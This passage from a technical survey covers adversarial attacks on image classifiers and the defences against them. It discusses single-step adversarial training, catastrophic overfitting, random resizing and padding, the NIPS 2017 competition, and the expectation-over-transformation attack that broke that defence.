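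$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(r),\qquad x^{adv}=x'+(\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}J(x',y)\big)$$

where r is a random draw from a bell curve for each pixel value. They set α to half the budget. At a budget of 16, each value first moves up or down by 8 at random and then by another 8 in the direction of the gradient, so it ends 16 below, 16 above or exactly at its original value. The attack still needs only one gradient computation.

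The table gives top-1 error at a budget of 16 on 10,000 random test images. All three attacks aim at the least likely class.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
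| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, using half the perturbation budget for a random step before the gradient step raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. This attack did better than two gradient steps, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions. But two gradient steps did slightly better on Inception-ResNet v2, the other adversarially trained network. The random step also helped against all three undefended networks, so the loss is somewhat rough near the original image even without adversarial training.

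Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem at first. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the new attack, and the network reached over 90% accuracy against it, but 20-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 18.0%.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The weakness arises when a network influences the attacks it is trained on. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used ensemble adversarial training, which alternates between computing attacks on the network in training and on one or more fixed, pre-trained networks. The network in training cannot weaken an attack computed on a fixed network, so it has to learn to classify the attacked images. Training Inception v3 this way took 280 passes over the data, compared with 187 for the earlier method.

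They tested the trained models with transfer attacks from Inception v4 and two ResNets, none of which had been used in training. The last column below shows the worst error over 20 such attacks at a perturbation budget of 16.

| Network and training | Clean error | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
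| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training reduced the worst transfer error by about 7 points compared with single-step training on both architectures. Adding a third fixed network to the Inception v3 ensemble reduced it by only another 0.6 points, which suggests that separating the attack from the network being trained matters more than using many fixed networks. Gradient masking also decreased. The one-step attack again reached 13–18% of the iterative attack's loss on the two Inception v3 networks, close to the 19% it reached on an undefended network.

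This defended against transfer attacks only. White-box iterative attacks and the attack with the random step caused about as much error as they had after ordinary single-step training.

The Inception-ResNet v2 version was the best of 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences at NIPS, a machine learning conference. It averaged 95.3% accuracy over the submitted attacks. The images were deliberately easy, and it classified 97.9% of them correctly without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, and most of the leading final entries built on it, including the entry that placed random resizing and padding in front of it. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The entry with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered images before passing them to the released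 network.

Later transfer attacks removed most of the protection. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that an attack by Wu and colleagues (2020) reduced their best network's accuracy to 22% at a budget of 16/255, compared with 73% under the most damaging of the original 20 transfer attacks. The new attack makes special use of the gradients that pass through skip connections, which let a signal bypass some of a network's layers.

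Kurakin and colleagues argued in 2016 that single-step training gave some indirect security because iterative examples transferred poorly. That argument depended on the attacks available at the time. Tramèr and colleagues stated a similar condition in their theoretical result, which bounds the error from a future transfer attack only if that attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training.

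### Single-step training with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived single-step training with a different random step in *Fast is better than free*. They start each perturbation at a random point between −ε and ε, take one FGSM step of 1.25ε and clip the result to the budget. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, training without the random start gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Training with the random start and the larger step gave 46.1%, compared with 50.7% for training on 7-step PGD with a similarly shortened schedule.

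Tramèr and colleagues' version allowed only two starting points for each pixel value and took a smaller gradient step. Wong and colleagues compared this version with the new one on MNIST over ten training runs. The older version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs succeeded and others failed completely. The new version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

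After the 2016 failure, a good result against PGD could still have been due to gradient masking, which a stronger attack would expose. Wong and colleagues verified small MNIST networks with mixed-integer programming, which can check every possible change within the budget. At a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the verified robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. This rules out masking for those networks, but the method is too slow for an ImageNet classifier.

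On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 models reached 43.4% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255, again under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Clean accuracy was 60.9% and 55.5% respectively, roughly 15 to 21 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50. The 2016 network had lost less than a point of clean accuracy but gained almost no robustness.

Wong and colleagues' FGSM training took 12.1 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The method from *Adversarial Training for Free!*, which updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient, took 52.2 hours on the same machine. It gave 43.3% and 31.1% robust accuracy, with clean accuracy 3 to 5 points higher than FGSM training. Much of the time saved came from general shortcuts: lower-precision arithmetic, smaller images early in training, and a learning rate schedule that needs only 15 passes over the data. Lower-precision arithmetic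 alone would have cut the free method's time to 38.8 hours. An FGSM pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones, because the attack and the weight update each need a gradient.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also described how single-step training usually fails. A network becomes moderately robust, and then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero, often within one pass over the data. They named this catastrophic overfitting. The drop occurs on training images as well as test images, unlike ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data.

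*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy during training would have seen a large improvement. The model had begun to classify FGSM images about as easily as clean ones, much as in the label-leaking experiment.

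Wong and colleagues used early stopping to avoid a total loss of robustness. After each pass through the training data, they ran a 5-step PGD attack on one batch, and they stopped training when accuracy under this attack dropped. A CIFAR-10 run that would have ended at zero robust accuracy kept 38.9%, but its clean accuracy was 71.1% instead of 85.2%.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by adding variety. Without it, training uses only changes of −ε and ε, and the network may learn to resist those values and nothing in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples with every change forced to −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, the same as with ordinary PGD training. Variety is therefore unnecessary when the attack is strong, but it might still help when the attack takes only one step.

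Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average perturbation smaller. For a step of size α, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value, ignoring the limits of the pixel range, is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With α = 1.25ε this equals 0.89ε, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so a smaller step should work equally well without any randomness. This held on CIFAR-10, where plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a full step of 8/255, all with early stopping.

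This also means that the random start only moves the problem to larger perturbation budgets. Without early stopping, it raised the largest budget at which training worked on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

FGSM relies on the gradient being nearly constant around an image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this by taking the cosine similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. During the collapse on CIFAR-10, this gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

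They reproduced the failure in a tiny network with four filters, which made the cause easier to see. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small amounts of noise. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as alignment falls:

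$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x,y),\,\nabla_x J(x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

where η is uniform random noise between −ε and ε. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, FGSM training collapsed to 0.0% with or without a random start, while GradAlign kept 28.9% and 10-step PGD training 33.2%. AutoAttack, a harder test, reduced the GradAlign figure to 20.6%.

GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating through the gradient. Plain FGSM training uses two gradients per image, so training with GradAlign takes roughly as long as computing six. Training on 2-step PGD uses only three, and at a perturbation budget of 8/255 it gave 48.4% robust accuracy, compared with 47.6% for GradAlign. GradAlign is worth the extra time mainly at large budgets, where 2-step training can also collapse.

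The pattern was different on ImageNet. The table shows clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, for a ResNet-50 trained and tested at each budget.

| Training by Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.7% / 42.1% | 56.9% / 30.6% | 51.5% / 20.6% |
| FGSM with random start | 59.3% / 41.1% | 55.3% / 27.8% | 36.6% / 0.1% |
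| FGSM with GradAlign | 61.8% / 41.4% | 57.8% / 30.5% | 51.5% / 20.3% |

Plain FGSM training did not collapse at any of the three budgets, and GradAlign did not improve on it. Training with a random start, which delays the collapse on CIFAR-10, collapsed at 6/255 after only about three passes through the data. This reversal may be due to chance, because repeating ImageNet training with different random seeds required too much compute.

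The plain FGSM result also weakens the case that the random start explains the 2020 success on ImageNet. A small, fixed budget may matter more, since the 2016 algorithm trained at budgets up to 16. That algorithm also used a different network, a different attack and a large share of clean images, and no experiment here separates these possible causes.

### Recent work on preventing the collapse

Researchers later studied what changes in the network just before it fails. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis based partly on papers from 2023 and 2024, Lin (2025) links the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Lin found that suppressing these examples can prevent the collapse. Lin also traces the failure to shortcuts in the network's layers that make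 it appear robust, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM at many step sizes. The network had been trained at 8/255. Its accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for one of 2/255, even though the smaller step is well within the training budget. They call this epsilon overfitting. It closely resembles the problem that led Kurakin and colleagues to draw training budgets at random ten years earlier.

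To detect the problem early, Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to make the attacked image with the gradient at the attacked image itself. Training already computes almost all of this, so the check adds very little computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, the similarity between the gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

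Their training method, SORA, uses the same information to choose the step size. It estimates v, the slope of the loss along the step direction after a step, divided by the slope before it, and averages this over recent batches. The largest step allowed in the next batch is

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}$$

up to a fixed cap, where α₀ is a base step size. If the loss were quadratic along the path, its slope would fall steadily and reach zero at this distance. A slope that halves over 4/255, for example, would reach zero at 8/255, and any longer step would overshoot the peak. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and α*. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse across several datasets and architectures with one set of tuning parameters. If that holds for new datasets, it is a practical advantage, because a long search for settings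 can use up the time that single-step training saves.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM, saving its weights and a running average of its recent weights every 100 batches. Between a version saved before the collapse and one saved after it, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

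Pan then moved gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value. Training therefore has almost no gradient to push the weights back once they drift. Tramèr and colleagues described two very different solutions with similarly low training loss. Pan's result is consistent with their account and adds that a path of nearly constant loss can connect the two.

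The proposed remedy is to measure PGD accuracy on validation images after each pass and, if that accuracy has dropped too far, replace the weights with their running average. Pan combined this reset with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and 27.2% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result was slightly above that of a multi-step reference and took about half the training computation. The reset did not fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too.

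The check needs a strong enough attack. During one collapse, accuracy rose to 86% under a 3-step PGD attack while the network was failing under 10-step PGD. Pan's largest test was on Tiny-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes, so it is still unknown whether the reset would prevent a collapse like the one at 6/255 on full ImageNet.

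## Random resizing and padding as a defence

Ensemble adversarial training protected ImageNet classifiers against many transfer attacks but left them vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks. Xie and colleagues tried to defend against these iterative attacks without any training, by randomly changing the size and position of each image just before the network classifies it. In their tests, this undid nearly all the damage from two iterative attacks but much less of the damage from FGSM. Attacks that accounted for many sizes and positions at once were considerably more successful.

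### The two random layers

For each image of 299 by 299 pixels, the defence picks a random whole number r between 299 and 330 and rescales the image to r by r pixels. It then places the result at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels and fills the rest of the frame with zeros. The convolutional network that classifies this frame needs no retraining, because it applies the same filters everywhere and can process a slightly larger image with its existing weights.

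An image rescaled to 320 pixels leaves 11 spare pixels in each direction. The left margin can be anything from 0 to 11 pixels wide, and so can the top margin, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 positions. In general, size r allows (332 − r)² positions, and the total over all sizes is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2=\sum_{k=2}^{33}k^2=\frac{33\cdot 34\cdot 67}{6}-1=12{,}528$$

Xie and colleagues call each combination of size and position a pattern. If every size is equally likely, some patterns are more likely than others. A given position at size 330 comes up once in 128 draws on average, and a given position at size 299 once in 34,848.

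The range of sizes is narrow because large changes in size would reduce accuracy on clean images. Within this range, the loss was small. On 5,000 images that all four test networks classified correctly without the random layers, accuracy with the layers was 97.3% for Inception v3, 98.3% for ResNet-v2-101, 99.3% for Inception-ResNet v2 and 99.2% for its ensemble-adversarially-trained version. The net loss on ordinary images may be smaller, because this test set had no misclassified images that the layers could correct.

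Xie and colleagues also tried shrinking the image to between 267 and 298 pixels and padding it back to 299, which gives the same number of patterns. This worked slightly worse under most attacks, and they attributed this to the detail lost in shrinking. That explanation fits three of the networks, but Inception v3 classified clean images better with shrinking, at 98.2% accuracy.

### The reasoning behind it

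Xie and colleagues started from an earlier suspicion that iterative attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to one network's weights. Classifying a resized and shifted image is much like classifying the original with a slightly different network, so a perturbation that does not transfer between networks may also fail when the image is resized.

A white-box attacker could include a fixed resizing step in the gradient calculation and attack the whole system. Choosing the size and padding at random is meant to prevent this, since the attacker cannot know which pattern the defence will use.

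The argument therefore holds only if iterative perturbations are fragile and attackers have no practical way to make them more robust. The tests supported the first assumption much better than the second.

Xie and colleagues expected single-step perturbations to survive resizing more often than iterative ones. They therefore proposed putting the random layers in front of a network that already resisted FGSM because of ensemble adversarial training.

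### DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Xie and colleagues tested their defence against FGSM and two iterative attacks. The iterative attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, whereas FGSM uses its full perturbation budget on every image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the case of a linear classifier with two classes. Its score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the decision boundary lies where the score is zero. With w for the gradient of the score, the shortest way to the boundary is

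$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool takes this step, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the predicted class changes. With many classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps towards the nearest one. The estimate is the gap between the current class's score and the rival's, divided by the length of that gap's gradient. The nearest rival need not have the second-highest score. For example, a rival with a gap of 4 and a gradient of length 2 is at a distance of 2, while one with a gap of 6 and a gradient of length 6 is at a distance of only 1.

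DeepFool's steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, so it enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the perturbation's ℓ2 norm averaged 0.19% of the image's. FGSM needed 4.7% when they used the smallest step that fooled the network on 90% of images. Part of this gap arises because FGSM does not try to keep the ℓ2 norm small.

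Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the search as a single optimisation problem. In the untargeted form that Xie and colleagues used, the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|+c\cdot\max\Big(Z_{y}-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where δ is the change to the image, y is the true class and each Z is a class score computed on the altered image. The second term falls as some wrong class overtakes the true one. The constant c sets the balance between fooling the network and keeping the change small, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still succeeds. They also write each altered pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimise w instead. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the attack never has to clip a value.

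The parameter κ sets the margin by which the wrong class must win. At zero, the optimiser only works on shrinking the change once the wrong class draws level. Carlini and Wagner used zero in their main tests. A larger κ produces a larger change that transfers better to other networks. Between two MNIST networks, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at a κ of about 20.

In Carlini and Wagner's tests on Inception v3, their untargeted attack produced perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Dividing by 518, the square root of the number of values in the image, and converting to the 0–255 pixel scale gives root-mean-square changes of about 0.16 and 0.45. FGSM with a budget of 2 changes every value by 2 on the same scale.

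Neither iterative attack has a fixed limit on perturbation size, so both succeed against almost any undefended network, and the useful measurement is normally how large a perturbation they needed. Xie and colleagues report accuracy instead. Their figures show how often a very small perturbation still fools the network after resizing, not robust accuracy at 8/255 or any other limit.

### Three levels of preparation

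Each attack needs a fixed network to compute gradients. Xie and colleagues varied how closely this network resembled the defended one, which used a new random pattern of resizing and padding at test time. They ran the defended network three times on each set of images and averaged the results.

In the "vanilla" scenario, the attacker does not know about the random layers and attacks the original network. In the single-pattern scenario, the attacker knows about them but designs the attack for only one pattern, the image at its original size padded with 16 pixels of zeros on every side.

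In the ensemble-pattern scenario, the attacker looks for one perturbation that fools the network under 21 resizing and padding patterns. Twenty of them place the image at 299, 307, 315 or 323 pixels, in one of the four corners or the centre. The last resizes it to 331 pixels, which fills the frame. The defence never draws 331, so the attack covers 20 of its 12,528 possible patterns. The attack took so much computation that Xie and colleagues ran it on only 500 of the 5,000 images.

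The table gives accuracy without the random layers and then with them. The first column of results uses the attacks from the vanilla scenario.

| Network and attack | No random layers | Vanilla | Single pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, FGSM at 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| Inception v3, FGSM at 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| Inception v3, DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
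| Inception v3, Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Ensemble-trained, FGSM at 2/255 | 84.4% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 88.9% |
| Ensemble-trained, FGSM at 10/255 | 90.2% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 87.9% |
| Ensemble-trained, DeepFool | 0.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
| Ensemble-trained, Carlini–Wagner | 0.9% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

Xie and colleagues report that Inception v3 with random resizing and padding kept 96.9% accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack computed without the random layers. Computing the attack against one fixed resizing and padding pattern gave the attacker no advantage, but computing it against 21 patterns lowered accuracy to 62.9%.

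FGSM was the more damaging attack on the defended Inception v3. At a budget of 10, the 21-pattern version reduced accuracy to 32.8%, practically the same as the 33.0% under ordinary FGSM with no defence. With only 500 images, a difference of several points could be chance, but there is no sign that the random layers still helped. The result was similar for ResNet-v2-101, with 21.7% accuracy with the layers and 20.4% without them.

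Comparing the 21 patterns with fresh random ones explains much of this. FGSM images at a budget of 10 left Inception v3 with 30.4% accuracy on the patterns used to make them and 32.8% on fresh ones, so they worked almost as well on new patterns. The Carlini–Wagner images left it with 0.6% on their own patterns and 62.9% on fresh ones. They were fitted to the 21 patterns, as expected from Xie and colleagues' theory, but still generalised far better than images made with only one pattern.

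An obvious next step was to attack more patterns at once. Xie and colleagues called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge, but Athalye and colleagues later reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% by averaging gradients over random draws of the resizing and padding.

The ensemble-trained network did best in every row, but only partly because of the random layers. It already kept 90.2% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at a budget of 10. Against the 21-pattern version, it kept 87.9% with the random layers, so they gave no visible benefit there either.

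### How little it takes to undo the perturbation

Xie and colleagues also tested resizing and padding separately, limiting each to a one-pixel change and again using 500 images. In the padding test, they enlarged the images to 330 pixels and padded them to 331, which allows four positions, one for each corner. They computed one attack for three corners together and tested it on the fourth. In the resizing test, they computed the attack at 330 pixels and classified the image at 331.

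| Inception v3 | One-pixel padding: patterns attacked | One-pixel padding: remaining pattern | One-pixel resizing: size attacked | One-pixel resizing: new size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at 2/255 | 36.4% | 39.6% | 30.8% | 56.2% |
| FGSM at 10/255 | 34.5% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.9% | 97.2% | 2.6% | 99.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.8% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 97.8% |

Moving the image by one pixel made almost all DeepFool perturbations fail, and enlarging it by one pixel did the same for both iterative attacks. FGSM perturbations mostly still worked after the shift, but less often after the resizing. Resizing looks more effective than padding, but the comparison favours it because the padding attack was designed for three patterns and the resizing attack for only one size.

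Neither test involved randomness. The defended network used one fixed pattern, and the attack failed only because it had been prepared for a different one. An attacker who knew about the fourth corner could have attacked it directly, with results like those in the columns for the attacked patterns. Xie and colleagues drew patterns at random so that the attacker could not know which one the network would use.

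They also replaced resizing and padding with small random changes of brightness, saturation, hue or contrast. The networks had been trained on images with such changes, so clean accuracy stayed above 99%. A random change of hue restored Inception v3 to 95.0% accuracy on DeepFool images and 72.1% on Carlini–Wagner images. The other three changes restored it to 79–90% on DeepFool images and 35–57% on Carlini–Wagner images. Under FGSM at 2/255, none of the four raised accuracy by more than five percentage points.

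Resizing and padding were clearly better than any of these, especially against the Carlini–Wagner attack. But if a slight change of hue defeats 95% of DeepFool's successful attacks, those images had barely crossed the decision boundary, and high accuracy on them is weak evidence of robustness to larger perturbations.

Classifying several random versions of an image and combining the answers helped only in some cases. Xie and colleagues tried up to 30 draws per image with the ensemble-trained network. In the 21-pattern attacks, more draws raised accuracy against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner but hardly changed it against FGSM. This makes sense because combining answers corrects a mistake that only a minority of patterns cause, and the FGSM images that fooled the network did so under nearly all patterns.

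### The NIPS 2017 competition

Xie and colleagues also entered the defence in the 2017 NIPS competition, which Google Brain organised. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on every image and then every defence on every attacked image. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

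The 5,000 test images were secret. The organisers collected new photographs, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand, which probably made the set easier than the ordinary validation images. They divided the images into batches of 100 and gave each batch a maximum-norm budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, chosen at random. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. Attackers could not send images to the defences and observe their outputs.

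A defence earned a point for each attacked image that it classified correctly. With A for the set of attacks, N for the number of images, d for the defence, a(Iₙ) for attack a's version of image n and yₙ for the true label, its score was

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_n))=y_n\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Attacks that crashed or ran out of time on any input did not count. Xie and colleagues write that their entry faced 156 attacks, but the published point totals imply that only 145 counted.

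The entry put the random layers in front of the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2. To raise accuracy, it resized images to between 310 and 330 pixels instead of 299 to 330, averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns per image, and flipped the image left to right in half of them. The narrower range leaves 3,794 combinations of size and position, or 7,588 with the flips.

*NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, the code page by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, lists very little added computation among the method's advantages. That is true for one draw, but with 30 draws the competition entry took a median of 126 seconds per batch, compared with 17 seconds for the ensemble-trained network alone.

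The defence using random resizing and padding scored 0.924 and came second of 107, behind a trained denoiser. The organisers' baseline, the ensemble-trained network without the random layers, scored 0.773 and came 56th.

| Defence | Rank | Average over attacks | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
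| Median filter | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Entry with the best worst case | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble-trained network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

### Attackers who could not adapt

A competition has an advantage over a test by the defence's own inventors, who have little reason to look hard for an attack that breaks it. Kurakin and colleagues argue that a contest between independent teams with an incentive to win is much closer to a real security situation, though they do not claim that its result is as conclusive as a proof. The attacks were also far stronger than those in a standard library. The best untargeted attack fooled the defences on 78% of images on average, compared with 35% for the FGSM baseline.

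The attackers in the competition had to guess what the other teams had built, and they could not query the models. Xie and colleagues say their random layers were unknown to the other teams, so nobody could design an adaptive attack against them. Athalye and colleagues would instead assume that any attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

The attackers guessed part of the defence correctly, which makes the gain from 0.773 to 0.924 hard to interpret. The ensemble-trained network was public, and both of the top two untargeted attacks used its gradients. Sangxia Huang, who wrote the second of these attacks, reports that it fooled this network on 87% of images at a budget of 16. The baseline therefore faced attacks computed on its own weights, while the entry with the random layers faced attacks computed without those layers. Its 15-point advantage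 reflects the attackers' failure to anticipate the layers at least as much as the layers' strength as a defence.

The fourth-placed entry suggests that such a surprise did not require randomness. Yerkebulan Berdibekov smoothed each image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 window, and passed the result to several adversarially trained networks. The defence scored 0.912 without any random step, and its accuracy under its worst attack was four points higher than that of random resizing. Using several networks probably contributed to the score too.

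Huang's attack came closer to a proper test of the defence. It averaged gradients over random rotations, stretches and similar distortions of the image so that the perturbation would survive unpredictable changes. Among the five highest-scoring untargeted attacks, it had the best worst-case result, fooling every defence on at least 34% of images. The top-ranked attack fooled the defence most resistant to it on only 14%.

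The scoring formula also rewarded defences for resisting weak attacks, because it gave every attack equal weight. Of the 156 submissions, 65 were targeted attacks, which the organisers found much weaker than untargeted ones. A real attacker would choose the strongest attack available, so accuracy under the worst attack is a better measure of security. Random resizing and padding had a worst-case accuracy of 25.2%.

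Even this figure can overstate a defence's robustness, because it is calculated as if the attacker had to use the same attack on every image. Athalye and colleagues recommend choosing the best attack for each image. If one attack fools a defence on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, both the average and the worst-attack accuracy are 50%, but an attacker who has both attacks can fool the defence on every image.

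## How the randomised defence was broken

The competition entrants had to attack random resizing and padding without knowing it was there. Athalye and colleagues had the published description and the code. In 2018 they reduced the accuracy of the defended Inception v3 to 0.0% while changing no pixel value by more than 0.031 (about 8/255). Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over random draws of the resizing and padding, so each step of the attack works against the range of possible resizings and paddings rather than just one.

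### The gradient of an average

Let t be one combination of size and position, drawn from the defence's distribution T, and let f(t(x)) be the network's output for the transformed image. The attacker cannot know which t the defence will draw, but can attack the average output over all of them:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

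The equality holds because the average is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so its derivative is the same weighted sum of the derivatives. The approximation replaces the full sum with k random draws. Each term is an ordinary gradient through the network and the transformation. Resizing and padding are easy to differentiate because every value in the padded frame is either zero or a simple combination of original pixel values.

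Suppose an image has two pixel values and the defence picks one of two transformations. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so the classifier is right while the margin is positive. The margin starts at 0.5 under both transformations. Its gradient is (4, −1) under the first and (1, 4) under the second, and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.2. If the margin is linear, the possible steps have the following effects.

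| Step | Change to the two values | Margin, first transformation | Margin, second transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Against the first gradient alone | (−0.2, +0.2) | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Against the average gradient, (2.5, 1.5) | (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The step against the first gradient alone fools the classifier under the first transformation but makes it more confident under the second. The step against the average fools it under both. (A step against the second gradient alone happens to be the same move, so an attacker who guessed that transformation would have been lucky.)

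Averaging the gradients helps an attacker only if the same change can lower both margins. If the second gradient were (−4, 1), the exact opposite of the first, any change that lowered one margin would raise the other. The protection from random resizing and padding therefore depends on whether one small change can fool the network at nearly all sizes and positions.

### The attack on Inception v3

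Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 random ImageNet images on an Inception v3 with 78.0% clean accuracy. They gave each image a random target class and ran an iterative attack, estimating the average gradient from random draws at every step. The attack reached its target on 100% of the images.

An attack counted as successful only if it worked in all 10 random draws of the image's size and position. A perturbation that works on 95% of draws would pass this test only 60% of the time, and to pass 99% of the time it would have to work on 99.9% of draws. The perturbations must therefore have fooled the network at almost every size and position.

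The 32.8% cited as the earlier accuracy is Xie and colleagues' lowest figure for Inception v3, from FGSM at 10/255 computed against 21 patterns. The two tests used different images, but this hardly matters because the later attack reduced accuracy to zero. That attack also had a smaller perturbation budget and was targeted.

Xie and colleagues had already computed iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, against several patterns together. Athalye and colleagues say that the earlier attack overfitted to its fixed set of patterns, which agrees with how often the Carlini–Wagner images failed on fresh ones. The new attack instead averaged over the defence's actual randomness, drawing fresh patterns at every step, so it had no fixed set to overfit to.

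The new attack could also use its whole budget, whereas DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner stop at the smallest change that works. FGSM images, which also use the whole budget, had transferred well to new patterns. So an iterative attack with a fixed budget might have succeeded even if computed against only the 21 patterns, but neither paper reports that experiment.

### Was attacking every pattern impossible?

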